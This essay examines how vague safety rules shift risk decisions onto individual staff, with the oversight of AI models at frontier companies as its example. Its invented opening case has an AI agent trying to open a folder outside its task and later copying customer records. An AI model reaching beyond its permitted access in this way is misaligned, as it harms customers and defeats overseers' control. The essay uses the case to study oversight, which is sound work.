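# When vague rules leave risk decisions to individuals, and what this means for the oversight of AI

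## How an unclear rule becomes one person's decision

Organisations that handle dangerous things, such as nuclear fuel, aircraft, medicines or highly capable AI models, write rules for the people who work with them, but those rules never cover every case. A rule is vague if its wording leaves open what it requires, when it applies or who must act on it. Whoever is dealing with the case then has to decide, often alone and short of time. Legal philosophers have argued about vague rules for decades, and safety researchers have studied how people apply rules in power plants, aviation and other hazardous industries. The same problem now arises at frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build the most capable AI models.

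In an invented case, an engineer at such a company reads the overnight log of an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own. The agent was reorganising a database, but at 3:12 it tried to open an unrelated folder. The system refused access, and the agent returned to the database and finished the job. Company policy requires staff to report "significant" anomalies to the safety team.

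The engineer first has to decide what "significant" means, because nobody has defined it. If it means unusual, she should report the entry. If it means harmful, she need not, because the agent damaged nothing. If it means a sign of possible harm later, she can't tell. She also has to decide what happened. The agent may have guessed a file path incorrectly, or it may have been trying to reach something it shouldn't, and the log fits both explanations. Her answer will depend partly on things the policy's author never thought about, such as how many odd entries she has seen this month, how the safety team received her last report, and whether she has a meeting at ten. She decides that it was a wrong guess and closes the log.

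A week later a colleague finds a similar entry and asks her about it. She says these things happen and aren't worth reporting. The team now has a working definition of "significant" that leaves out refused attempts to open other folders. Nobody wrote it down, and the safety team does not know it exists. Courts also narrow vague words case by case, but unlike her remark, their rulings are public and a higher court can reverse them.

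### Four ways for a rule to be vague

The engineer's trouble came from an undefined term. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated this problem with a ban on vehicles in a public park, which Frederick Schauer, writing in the *New York University Law Review*, calls "the most famous hypothetical in the common law world". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* describes a real case. British law made it an offence to use a vehicle on a road without pneumatic tyres. Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on a chicken coop and pulled it down the road behind a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not think a chicken coop was a vehicle. In 1951 the appeal court held that it was one for the purposes of that Act, since the law existed partly to protect road surfaces and iron wheels damage them. The two courts seem to have disagreed about how broadly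 to read the word in light of the law's purpose, which a dictionary could not have settled. The meaning of "significant" also depends on purpose, in this case whether the company collects reports to count harm already done or to catch early signs of trouble.

A rule can also be clear about what to do but unclear in its scope, meaning the people, places and times it covers. For example, "Wear a hard hat on site" doesn't specify whether the site includes the car park, or whether the rule applies to a driver who steps out of a van for one minute to deliver a parcel.

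A rule can also be unclear because it doesn't name who is responsible for following it. Suppose a notice in a plant reads "Check the valve before every shift". The outgoing and incoming crews can each believe the check is the other's job and leave the valve unchecked, even though both know exactly what the check involves.

The remaining kind is a conflict with another goal, very often a deadline. A mechanic must inspect every bolt on a train's wheels and must also have the train ready at six. At ten to six, half the bolts are still unchecked. Each instruction is exact on its own, but nobody has told the mechanic which one takes priority, so it is unclear what the inspection rule now requires. These kinds often occur together. The engineer had an undefined word, a meeting at ten, and possibly some doubt about whether the policy covered agents working inside the company.

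### Rules, standards and the room they leave

Legal theorists use "rule" in a narrower sense than the everyday one, and contrast it with "standard". In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts ("stop at 100"), whereas a standard ("stop if unsafe") gets its content only afterwards, when somebody judges what a person did. Rules therefore typically take more work to write but less to apply, both for the person deciding how to act and for the judge later on. Kaplow also expects people's conduct to reflect a rule more closely when they can easily find out how it applies to what they are about to do.

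The engineer's employer had chosen a standard, which saved it some drafting but left her to work out what the standard required. It could instead have written a rule requiring her to report every attempt by an agent to open a folder outside its task. She would then have reported the entry without much thought. But she would also have reported hundreds of mistyped file paths, and the rule would not have covered an agent that did something alarming inside its own folder. Lawyers call these two faults overinclusion and underinclusion. What people ordinarily call a vague rule is usually a standard in Kaplow's sense, but not always. For example, an exact numerical limit is still vague if it doesn't name an owner.

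Discretion is the room a rule leaves the person applying it to choose among several permitted actions, including doing nothing. Whether an unclear word creates such room is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hart held that the law leaves judges a choice in at least some borderline cases, while Ronald Dworkin held that a right answer virtually always exists. On Hart's view, the engineer may have been permitted either to report or to keep quiet, whereas on Dworkin's the engineer may have got it wrong. *Understanding Discretion*, a thesis chapter on prosecutors, instead uses the word for the act of reaching a reasoned decision about what to do. The difference matters when gathering evidence because an outsider can estimate the room by reading the rule, but has to watch people at work to learn how they use that room.

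Employers often leave room in rules deliberately, and organisation theorists have several explanations for this. Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, found two rival views in the research on safety rules. One treats rules as limits imposed on workers from above, the other as guidance that experts adapt to the situation. The psychologist Gudela Grote, in a chapter of Le Coze and Journé's *Compliance and Initiative in the Production of Safety* (2024), proposes matching the type of rule to the amount of uncertainty. When the right action is known, an action rule should spell it out, and if there is slight uncertainty, the writer can add a phrase such as "if needed". When people must choose among several actions as information comes in, a process rule should guide how they gather that information and whom they coordinate with. When nobody can reduce the uncertainty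 beforehand, the only option left is a goal rule, which sets priorities. By this scheme, "report significant anomalies" suits the engineer's problem poorly because it prescribes one action but leaves open when to take it. She needed a process rule that told her which other logs to look at and whom to ask next.

A workaround is an unofficial way of getting work done when the official procedure blocks it, does not fit or is unclear. *Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) defines the term broadly, as almost any purposeful change by which people get past an obstacle to their own goals or the organisation's. One of its examples is insurance call-centre staff who type dummy data into compulsory fields because the system will not otherwise give them a price. *Conceptualizing Workarounds* (Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk, 2019) proposes a narrower definition, in which a workaround is another path to the same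 goal when an obstacle blocks the designed one. This would exclude one of Alter's other examples, doctors who choose diagnosis codes with their own pay in mind, because no official route to that goal ever existed. The narrower definition suits safety work better, since it separates people who are trying to do the job from people who are gaming it. The engineer applied the policy as she understood it, which is not a workaround under either definition. It would have been one if the reporting form had demanded a severity grade that she could not give, and she had mentioned the entry in a team chat instead.

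Filing the report would have been an escalation, which means passing a concern to someone with more authority or a duty to respond. Her decision depended on a threshold, the level of evidence or capability at which a rule requires action. The policy didn't set one, so she used her own, and a colleague may have a different one. Any threshold can lead to a miss (failing to act on a real danger) or a false alarm (acting on a harmless case). Other things equal, a lower threshold for reporting means fewer misses and more false alarms. The safety team sees every false alarm that reaches it, but a miss like the engineer's stays hidden until something goes wrong or somebody rereads the log.

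### Who does safety work at an AI company

Engineers train and run the models and see their logs. Red-teamers test a model by trying to make it fail or cause harm. Account reviewers read user activity flagged by automated filters or complaints, and decide whether to leave an account open, close it or pass the case on. On-call responders must react to alerts during their shifts, including at night. Above them, a safety committee advises on whether a model is safe enough to release, executives make the major decisions, and a board oversees the executives.

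The published names for these roles differ between companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions a Safety Advisory Group, response teams that investigate and contain incidents, and a Safety and Security Committee of the board. Anthropic committed in its first safety policy to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic must also brief its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees outside management, which can ask for external review of the company's risk reports.

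Responsibility for safety can also change hands. In July, Chen (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the job. In August, Constantin (2026) relayed in *OpenAI preparedness team* a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this, saying the team remains. Either way, employees who learned in May whom to approach with a worry may have had reason to check again by the end of the summer.

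Most of these roles connect to a frontier safety framework, a developer's published document on how it assesses severe risks from its most capable models and what it does about them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and describes the current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as voluntary. These frameworks typically set capability thresholds. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so people at the top of the company have to use judgment as well as those at the bottom.

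The law now covers part of this. OpenAI wrote its newer framework to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI (2026) still describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

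A log entry at 3:12 falls far short of 50 deaths. For smaller events, OpenAI has an incident response plan with procedures for judging whether an event qualifies as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Those procedures begin once a *potential* incident has been identified, which can happen through automated monitoring, a user's complaint, a call from a journalist or escalation by an employee. An employee who has decided that a log entry is unimportant will not escalate it.

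### Who decides, whose judgment counts, and who takes the blame

People who ask who is responsible for a safety decision can mean three different things. One is who formally decides. At the engineer's company that is the safety team, which has the authority to call an anomaly serious and stop the agent. Legal responsibility can lie even further from the person who reads the logs, with a company as a whole. OpenAI, for example, names OpenAI OpCo LLC as responsible for complying with the Californian act and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the European code.

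Or they may want to know whose judgment settles the matter in practice. A fair test is whose different opinion would have changed the outcome. At 3:12 the engineer's would have, but the safety team's would not, because the entry never reached the team. An executive with full formal power may also sign whatever the committee recommends, in which case the committee's judgment settles the matter.

Whoever made the decision may also be blamed for it later. Suppose that a month later the agent does get into a folder and copies customer records. Investigators find the earlier entry in the logs, and to them it looks significant. Le Coze observes, in the introduction to his volume with Journé, that as safety rules have multiplied it has become easier, after an event, to find one that somebody breached. He also summarises a chapter by Paul Almond on middle managers, who get difficult jobs done for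 the organisation and may lose its support if a breach comes to light. Legal philosophers know a version of this problem. If the law did not settle a borderline case, a judge who rules on it holds someone to a duty they did not definitely have at the time. An engineer disciplined for missing a "significant" anomaly could make the same complaint, with some justice.

Do frontier AI companies leave critical decisions to engineers, testers, account reviewers and on-call staff in this way, and does that make safety less reliable? The answer depends mostly on whose judgment settles these decisions in practice, which is the hardest part for outsiders to see. The companies' published frameworks show who formally decides and how much the wording leaves open, but not what staff do when they are busy. Field studies show how people handle unclear rules, but in older industries with other hazards. Experiments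 can isolate the effect of a single word, but participants usually have little at stake. Trials of fixed triggers provide some evidence on whether a more exact rule would work better. The evidence from AI companies themselves consists of staff surveys and a small number of incidents from 2025 and 2026. Outsiders mostly heard of those incidents because something had gone wrong, so the incidents can establish that such decisions happen, but not how often they happen or how often they turn out well.

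## What organisation theory and a simple error model predict

When the engineer told her colleague that such entries weren't worth reporting, she was in effect making policy. Lipsky's classic *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) describes how this happens among police officers, teachers, judges, welfare clerks and others who deal with the public directly. Lipsky argued that their decisions, routines and ways of coping with pressure effectively become the agency's policy. Police officers, for example, can't arrest everyone they see breaking a law, so they choose whom to arrest, and those choices add up to the law enforcement that a neighbourhood gets. Similarly, prison guards file damaging reports on inmates for "silent insolence", and each guard decides which looks count as insolent.

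The cause is mostly workload. These workers learn in training to respond to each person individually, but they have too many cases and too little time, so they sort people into types and handle each type much the same way. Lipsky blames the structure of the work more than the workers themselves, who generally believe they are doing their best.

Writing more rules doesn't necessarily reduce this discretion. American welfare departments had so many constantly changing regulations that nobody could expect clerks to follow more than the basic ones. Police officers had so many laws to enforce that they had to do it selectively. An AI company that adds a page of policy after every incident could end up in the same position.

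Lipsky's theory fits some jobs at AI companies better than others. He says that most low-level workers have less discretion than the ones he describes. An account reviewer's job is fairly close to a welfare clerk's, since both involve a queue of cases with a person affected by each one. An engineer reading logs has more time and no client. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* objects that Lipsky pays too little attention to managers' discretion. That objection applies to the engineer's company, where somebody senior chose the word "significant" and could have defined it.

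Kaplow's comparison of costs suggests one reason to leave a reporting rule vague, because the extra work of writing an exact rule is worthwhile only if the same kind of case comes up often. Suppose an exact rule takes 40 hours to write and a vague one takes two. An engineer needs five minutes per case to apply the exact rule, or thirty to work out what the vague one requires. The exact rule takes 38 more hours to write but saves 25 minutes per case, so it saves time overall from the 92nd case onward. Refused attempts to open folders might reach that number within weeks, but a strange new behaviour that turns up twice a year would take 46 years.

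The safety team would spend the 38 hours, while the half-hours fall on engineers all over the company, so the people who could write the rule don't bear most of the burden of leaving it unwritten. A busy engineer may also guess in two minutes instead of spending the half-hour. The vague wording then leads to wrong decisions rather than lost time, and wrong decisions are much harder to count than hours.

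### Limits from above or working knowledge

The two views of safety rules that Hale and Borys found lead to opposite judgments of people who depart from a rule. The first view treats rules as limits set from above, so a violation is bad behaviour that managers should suppress. The second treats them as guidance for experts, whose competence is largely the ability to adapt rules to varied real situations. A mechanic who does a job in a different order from the manual is breaking a rule under the first view but may be showing skill under the second.

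Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, objects that studies of accidents, which could be used to argue for strict compliance, look only at flights that went wrong. He cites one, done for an aircraft manufacturer, in which pilots' deviation from basic procedure was a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. Crews on uneventful flights may deviate just as often. If crews departed from procedure before 80% of crashes and also on 80% of safe flights, the deviations would be no evidence of what caused the crashes.

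The main argument for discretion is that rule-writers can't foresee every situation. Even a complete set of procedures would leave something to judgment, because somebody has to recognise that this smoke, or this log entry, is the kind the procedure covers, and any rule for recognising it would also take judgment to apply. Dekker's example is the checklist airline pilots run through before landing. Most items on it are mechanical, and engineers could automate them all, but when he wrote, no airline had a fully automated checklist, because approaches differ in timing, workload and priorities.

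Strict compliance can also stop work or kill people. Workers in a labour dispute can halt a workplace by following every rule. In the Mann Gulch wildfire of 1949, the firefighters who died were the ones who kept carrying their tools, as their organisation required. Some dangerous work also goes well with hardly any written procedure. Researchers who studied US Navy aircraft carriers found that crews learned to handle new and heavier aircraft at sea with little of the process written down, and the carriers have a remarkable safety record. The argument against relying on specific rules is strongest for new technology, because nobody can write a specific rule about a behaviour that no system has yet shown.

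Hopkins, in *Risk-management and rule-compliance*, argues instead that risk management, the weighing of dangers case by case, offers very little guidance to the people who finally have to act. He holds that they need rules, and that organisations should turn their risk management into rules where possible. Some historical cases support him. In his introduction to the volume he edited with Journé, Le Coze recalls the train fire at Meudon in 1842, which killed 55 passengers, many of them trapped because staff had locked the carriage doors after departure. The railway then stopped locking them. The Titanic carried half the lifeboats it needed, and later ships had to carry enough for everyone. Once these dangers were understood, leaving the decision to a conductor or captain would have gained nothing.

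Hopkins and Dekker therefore disagree less than they appear to. Rules work best against dangers that people already understand, and discretion is hardest to replace when people don't understand the danger. But the person facing a danger often can't tell which kind it is.

Dekker calls the result a double bind. When something goes wrong, others blame people for being inflexible if they stuck to a procedure that no longer fit, and for deviating if they adapted it. He illustrates this with an airliner that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998. The pilots smelled burning and then saw smoke. The co-pilot wanted to descend fast and suggested dumping fuel early, so that the aircraft would be light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too quickly, worked through the checklists for smoke and fire, and put off the decision about fuel. The fire spread, the aircraft became uncontrollable,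 and all 229 people on board died. A fast descent might have failed too, so the crash doesn't prove the co-pilot right. At the time neither man knew how bad the fire was or how long they had.

According to Dekker, pressure to comply makes one side of the bind worse, because people who expect punishment for deviating will want more evidence before they deviate, and gathering it takes time they may not have. He recommends that organisations study the gap between procedure and practice and train people to judge when to adapt, though he admits that how to train this "remains elusive". Hale and Borys propose a similar but more detailed framework, in which the people who follow the rules would help write them and then keep them up to date in regular talks with their supervisors, who would consult technical, safety and legal experts. They offered the framework for testing in the field, so it is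 not yet a finding.

### Practical drift

Adaptation looks less attractive when several groups do it at once. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. In his book *Friendly Fire*, the army officer Scott Snook attributed the accident partly to what he called practical drift.

Drift begins because people write rules for the worst case, in which every unit depends closely on the others. On most days they don't, so the rules seem excessive and each unit trims them to suit its own work. When nothing bad happens, the trimmed version becomes normal, and the next change is again only a small step. Writers on the Challenger space shuttle launch have described a similar process. Snook adds that each unit still expects the others to follow the written rules, which does no harm until the units do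 depend closely on one another.

*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* (Leveson, Allen and Storey) describes what had changed in Iraq before the accident. Written orders said that fighters must sweep the no-fly zone before any allied aircraft entered. Allied helicopters flew so often to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone, that they had an official exception, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. The helicopter crews also used a different radio frequency from the fighters. Briefings had simplified the rules of engagement, which left some pilots unaware of parts of them. The lead fighter pilot misidentified the helicopters as Iraqi and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman said "tally two", and later testified that he had meant only that he saw two helicopters. The lead pilot took this as confirmation and didn't wait for approval from the officer responsible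 for the engagement.

Leveson and colleagues see this more as inadequate control at every level of command than as drift, and testimony by helicopter pilots is good evidence for their view. The pilots said that six months before the accident they had complained that fighters were locking radar onto them too often, and had argued that they urgently needed to be able to talk to the fighters. They got new radios only after the accident. On this reading, the people at the bottom did escalate the problem, but the people above them failed to act.

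Both readings fit the facts, but a single accident provides little evidence for one over the other. An official familiar with the investigations said that they had identified over 130 different mistakes, enough to support most theories of accidents. The exception for the helicopters was official, so this kind of drift only requires that one group changes its practice and another doesn't hear about it. It can happen without anyone breaking a rule or even using a workaround.

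The theories differ most clearly over what happens if managers tighten the rules, as military headquarters did after the shootdown with documents several inches thick. If rules describe the best way known to do a job, tightening them should mean fewer accidents. Dekker expects that more people would fail to adapt when they should. Lipsky would expect staff to choose which of the new rules to follow. Leveson and colleagues would presumably ask whether anyone higher up checks that the rules still work.

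### Three reviewers with different thresholds

None of these theories gives numbers, but a simple model from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, shows how large the effects could be. Suppose account reviewers at an AI company give every case a score for how suspicious it looks. Scores for harmless cases follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). Scores for dangerous cases follow N(2,1), so they are usually higher, but the two curves overlap. The rule tells reviewers to act on "seriously suspicious" cases but doesn't define the phrase, so each reviewer has their own threshold.

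| Reviewer | Acts above | Dangerous cases missed | False alarms among harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| Middle | 1.0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Relaxed | 1.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% |

The cautious reviewer misses dangerous cases that score below 0.5, which is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean for dangerous cases. These make up 6.7% of dangerous cases. The same reviewer raises a false alarm on harmless cases that score above 0.5, which make up 30.9% of harmless cases. The relaxed reviewer misses 30.9% of dangerous cases and raises a false alarm on 6.7% of harmless ones.

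If the three share the work equally, each kind of error averages about 17.8%. If they all used 1.0, each would average 15.9%. In 300 dangerous cases, the company would miss about 53 instead of 48. A manager who saw only these overall figures might decide that the vague wording adds about two percentage points to each error rate and isn't worth fixing.

But the average combines two very different miss rates. The cautious reviewer misses about 1 in 15 dangerous cases, and the relaxed one misses nearly 1 in 3. They would decide differently on every case that scores between 0.5 and 1.5, which is 24% of dangerous cases and 24% of harmless ones, so the outcome of those cases depends on who reviews them. The risk is greater if a dangerous user can try again. If they open new accounts until the relaxed reviewer picks one up, the miss rate is 30.9%, whatever the average is.

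The comparison with 1.0 assumes that a miss and a false alarm are equally costly and that dangerous and harmless cases are equally common. Neither is realistic. In general, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

1 + ½ ln [(harmless cases × cost of a false alarm) ÷ (dangerous cases × cost of a miss)].

When dangerous and harmless cases are equally common and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the logarithm is zero and the best threshold is 1.0. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold falls to about −0.15. Even the cautious reviewer's threshold is then too high, and the company should accept false alarms on 56% of harmless cases. If the two errors are equally bad but only one case in a thousand is dangerous, the best threshold rises to about 4.5, and reviewers should hardly ever act. If danger is that rare and a miss is also a thousand times as bad as a false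 alarm, the two effects cancel and the best threshold returns to 1.0. So a reviewer who sets a personal threshold is also deciding how bad a miss is, which most people would expect the company to decide.

Rarity also means that most of the alarms reviewers see every day are false. In 100,000 cases of which 100 are dangerous, reviewers with a threshold of 1.0 would catch 84 dangerous cases and raise about 15,850 false alarms, or nearly 190 for each dangerous case they caught. They could easily conclude that the alarms mean nothing, even when the threshold is right.

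The model also assumes that all three reviewers read the same score from the same case, but real reviewers get tired or lack context. If each reading carries a random error with a standard deviation of 1, misses at a threshold of 1.0 rise from 15.9% to 24.0%, a much larger loss than differing thresholds cause. If reviewers instead had enough information to move the dangerous cases from a mean of 2 to a mean of 3, a threshold of 1.5 would bring both error rates down to 6.7%. This is close to Dekker's argument that organisations can't escape the double bind by moving the criterion, and have to improve people's judgment instead.

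A second reviewer helps only if the two make independent mistakes. Suppose both use a threshold of 1.0 and the company acts if either wants to. If their mistakes were fully independent, only 2.5% of dangerous cases would get past both, but the false alarm rate would rise to 29%. The second reviewer changes nothing if both read the same score.

### Noise and bias

The spread between the three reviewers is noise, which is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. Bias is error in one direction. A team can have either without the other. The three reviewers are noisy, but their average threshold is 1.0, so under the equal-cost assumption they have no bias. Three relaxed reviewers who all use 1.5 would have no noise, but they would miss 30.9% of dangerous cases.

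The average squared distance from the best threshold equals the squared bias plus the variance between reviewers. This is 0 + 0.17 for the mixed team and 0.25 + 0 for the three relaxed reviewers. The relaxed team does slightly worse overall, with misses and false alarms averaging 18.8%, against 17.8% for the mixed team, and much worse if misses do more harm than false alarms. A company that trains its reviewers until they agree removes the variance between them, but it may have trained them all to use the wrong threshold.

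Something similar happened when the engineer answered her colleague, who might otherwise have reported the entry. Their agreement reduced the noise between them, but both now leaned towards silence. Thresholds would also drift towards silence if staff heard about their false alarms but not their misses. Suppose a team starts with a threshold of 1.0 and raises it by 0.1 a month because the safety team keeps sending back harmless reports. It would miss 31% of dangerous cases after five months and half of them after ten, though each month would look much like the one before. Experiments can measure how much noise organisations have by giving several people the same case.

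### When several people see the same thing

So far each case has gone to one person. Often several people see the same problem, and the chance that nobody escalates it depends on whether they rely on each other to do so. If five people each escalate independently with probability 0.3, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.7 to the fifth power, or 17%. If each relies on the others and the probability falls to 0.1, the chance of silence rises to 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%.

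Whether people would really fall back that far depends on what they expect of one another. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a game in which one volunteer is enough to provide something that everyone wants. Suppose that solving the problem is worth U to each of N people and that speaking up costs the speaker K, which is less than U. A person who speaks ends up with U − K for certain. A person who stays silent gets U if at least one of the others speaks. If each speaks with probability p, people are indifferent between the two when

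(1 − p)^(N − 1) = K/U.

If the burden of speaking equals 24% of the solution's value, two people would each speak with probability 0.76, and both would stay silent 6% of the time. Five people would each speak with probability 0.3, which gives the 17% chance of silence above. With fifteen people, the probability that each speaks drops to about 0.1, and the chance that nobody speaks is 22%. Larger groups are only moderately less reliable in this model. Laboratory groups don't show as steady a decline as the model predicts.

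To reach 59%, five people would have to behave as if there were fifteen. This could happen if each of them overestimates how many others have noticed the problem, or how willing the others are to speak. *The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) gives some evidence that people rely on each other in this way. The researchers surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a Fortune 500 electronics company, and ran experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults. People were less willing to raise a problem when they thought that others knew about it too, according to *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019), a summary by the University of Maryland's business school. This held after the researchers controlled for whether people felt safe to speak and thought it would help. Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest where colleagues had good relationships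 with managers, since everyone can then assume that somebody better placed will mention the problem. The company survey was correlational and the experiments used invented settings, so the studies are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

The chance that nobody speaks up also depends on the stakes. In Diekmann's game, doubling the value of a solution lowers the chance that all five stay silent from 17% to 7%. *Cooperation as a volunteers dilemma and the strategy of conflict* similarly argues that greater damage from inaction makes it more likely that somebody acts. This is reassuring about obvious disasters, but less so about a log entry that may mean nothing, because people respond to the damage they expect. The burden of reporting matters too. If reporting is one person's job, and that person does it 90% of the time while the other four each still report 10%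 of the time, the chance of silence drops from 59% to 7%.

Whether the five people decide independently matters even more. They may all have heard the same remark about what is worth reporting. If they always decide alike, and each speaks with probability 0.3, all five are silent 70% of the time, the same as one person alone.

### Predictions

The theories and the two calculations lead to several predictions, and evidence could count against any of them.

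- People who apply the same vague rule to the same case should often disagree, and more exact wording should bring them closer together. If they agree just as well under vague wording, then shared training or common sense is filling the gap, and the reviewer model exaggerates the problem.
- Exact wording should not reliably make decisions better on average. It should help where cases recur and people understand the danger, and do worse on new kinds of case. A trial that measures only agreement can't distinguish a good threshold from a bad one.
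- If Kaplow's costs explain how companies write their policies, they should have exact rules for frequent events and standards for rare ones. A vague rule about something that happens every day would need another explanation, such as managers who don't bear the cost of the vagueness or who want to keep room for themselves.
- Practice should move away from the written rule in small steps, and mostly towards whatever saves the people involved time and trouble. They should describe what they do as normal. Where misses are visible and false alarms are cheap, the drift should be weaker or go the other way.
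- After an incident, investigators should often find that several people had noticed something and that none of them had clear responsibility for reporting it. Finding instead that people did report, and that those above them did nothing, would support Leveson and colleagues' emphasis on control from above.
- Stricter enforcement should reduce the number of bad improvisations and increase the number of people who follow a procedure after it has stopped making sense. If the second number doesn't rise, Dekker's double bind is weaker than he thinks, and the case for exact rules is correspondingly stronger.

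## What field studies of workplaces have found

Researchers who observe people at work find departures from the rules almost everywhere, but vague wording is the cause less often than the theories might suggest. In most of the cases they describe, the rule was clear, and people broke it because it took too long to follow, didn't fit the job or got in the way of production.

### How often people depart from a written procedure

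Some of the best counts of how often workers depart from written procedures come from petrochemical work in the southern United States. For *Towards a Worker-Centered Framework for Categorizing Procedural Adaptations*, Ashraf, Peres and Sasangohar (2026) used hard-hat cameras to film 14 experienced operators filling rail cars and trucks with chemicals. Each filling has 30 to 40 written steps. Three coders compared the videos with the procedures and found a departure in 32.9% of 1,422 steps. Operators did about 15% of the steps in a different order and about 10% by a different method. In about 8% they left something out or added something.

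The operators completed every filling successfully, which Ashraf and colleagues take as a sign that the departures were mostly useful adaptations. This is weak evidence about safety, because the videos cover only 40 fillings. If one filling in a thousand ended in a serious spill, there would be a 96% chance of seeing none in 40.

Before discussing the steps, the three coders disagreed on 25% of them about whether, or how, the operator had departed from the procedure. They did so even though they had been trained, had a written procedure and a video they could replay, and had no production to worry about.

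Managers tend to estimate less deviation from procedures than workers do. In *The realities of procedure deviance*, Mendoza, Liu and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 workers who used procedures at a large chemical company and 13 administrators. On average, the workers said they deviated 30.8% of the time, while the administrators estimated 19.8%. Answers in both groups ranged from 0% to 90%, so neither average is very stable. Three administrators based their estimates on internal error reports, and their average was 5%. Such reports presumably leave out most deviations that caused no trouble. The safety team at the AI company in the opening example had the same problem, since it knew only about anomalies that somebody had reported.

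Nearly half of the workers said that they deviated from procedures more on tasks they did often, because they knew the tasks well enough to do them their own way. One described finishing everything at the bottom of a rail car before climbing to the top, regardless of the order in the procedure. This fits the prediction that people drift towards whatever saves them trouble and come to see the result as normal. An operator whom Ashraf and colleagues interviewed called one such habit "just like a common kind of a practice". But vague wording explains little of this deviation, because the procedures gave the steps in order.

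### When the wording really was unclear

The most direct evidence on vague wording comes from a study of a water utility, *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021). One researcher spent three months there and rode with six repair crews, ten operators in all. Before a hazardous job, the leading operator had to go through a checklist on a tablet and mark whether each safety control was in place. The crews disagreed about which tools counted as "machinery" and who was an "authorised person", so they also disagreed about which items were impossible to satisfy. Some ticked the impossible items, some left them blank and some put a cross.

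Yet the crews did the work itself in much the same way. This counts against a simple version of the reviewer model, in which different readings of a rule lead directly to different decisions. When the researcher asked about the impossible items, crews pointed to what the job required and to the standard tools they all carried, and these seem to have shaped their decisions more than the wording did. An engineer reading an odd log entry has no broken pipe in front of her, so she and her colleagues have less to steer them towards the same action. The case also suggests that checklists can be a poor guide to practice, since an auditor would have found differences between the crews' checklists that did not exist in their work.

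Vagueness did more harm in road maintenance. For *Catching them at it*, Iszatt-White (2007) observed and interviewed road workers at a large British company and sat in on safety meetings. A site agent told her that plans of buried pipes and cables were unreliable, and that detectors showed something was there but not what it was. He said the safety regulator's advice was "Dig with caution", which is hard to do with a mechanical digger. So crews dug a trial hole by hand, and if they met concrete they used a hydraulic breaker, which exposed them to more noise and vibration. The advice left them to decide how much of that exposure to accept to avoid hitting a pipe or cable.

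The company's safety motto, "if it ain't safe, don't do it", was even vaguer. Workers ran across three lanes of live motorway to put up signs, and one of the company's safety advisers wondered aloud why they did it, given the motto. A member of the personnel staff complained that people used the motto to get out of jobs they didn't want to do, and that she had no good answer to them.

Unclear rules can also make people too careful. Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, interviewed 12 members of a Dutch air force squadron and collected 33 situations in which their goals conflicted. One concerned the rules of engagement, which set when the military may use force and how much. These were sometimes hard to interpret, and people held back for fear of breaking them by accident. The researchers judged that this hurt safety and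 made it harder to build expertise. Someone in the squadron then wrote a briefing that explained the rules and their background, and other units received it too.

Harvard Gazette's *When problem-solving is a problem* (2002) describes how Anita Tucker, then a doctoral student at Harvard Business School, watched hospital nurses at work for 239 hours. If a new patient arrived with unclear medication instructions, some nurses tracked down the physician and confirmed them.

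How people handled unclear wording may therefore depend on whether they could easily reach someone who knew what it meant. A nurse can phone a doctor, but a road crew can't get a regulator to say how much caution a particular trench requires. Four workplaces are too few to establish this, but they suggest that the engineer's employer could have helped a good deal by giving her someone to ask, even without a better definition of "significant".

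### When people broke rules they understood

In *The Blameworthiness of Health and Safety Rule Violations*, Mascini (2005) asked whether people who break safety rules are free to follow them. He studied a Dutch factory that makes coke, a fuel produced from coal. He accompanied shifts for a month, and three years later interviewed 69 people and collected 104 questionnaires. Staff rated healthy and safe production at 4.6 out of 5, far above pay or profits. They followed most of the rules but regularly broke some of them.

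Sometimes following the rule was just a nuisance. A repairman had two bolts left to grind in a place with a danger of gas and fire, and he had already moved the hoses and extinguishers to another oven. Fetching them would have added half an hour of work, so he ground the bolts quickly while a colleague kept watch.

In other cases a supervisor wanted the rule broken. On an ordinary weekday, a mechanical inspector needed a permit, fire extinguishers and a carbon monoxide test before anyone could weld near the gas-cleaning plant. Once, when something had gone wrong with production, the crew did only the test before starting work. The inspector said that people made a joke of it when he raised such things. In another case, an operator refused to go down into a tank in a makeshift crane basket. His supervisor did the job himself and afterwards kept reminding him that it had gone fine.

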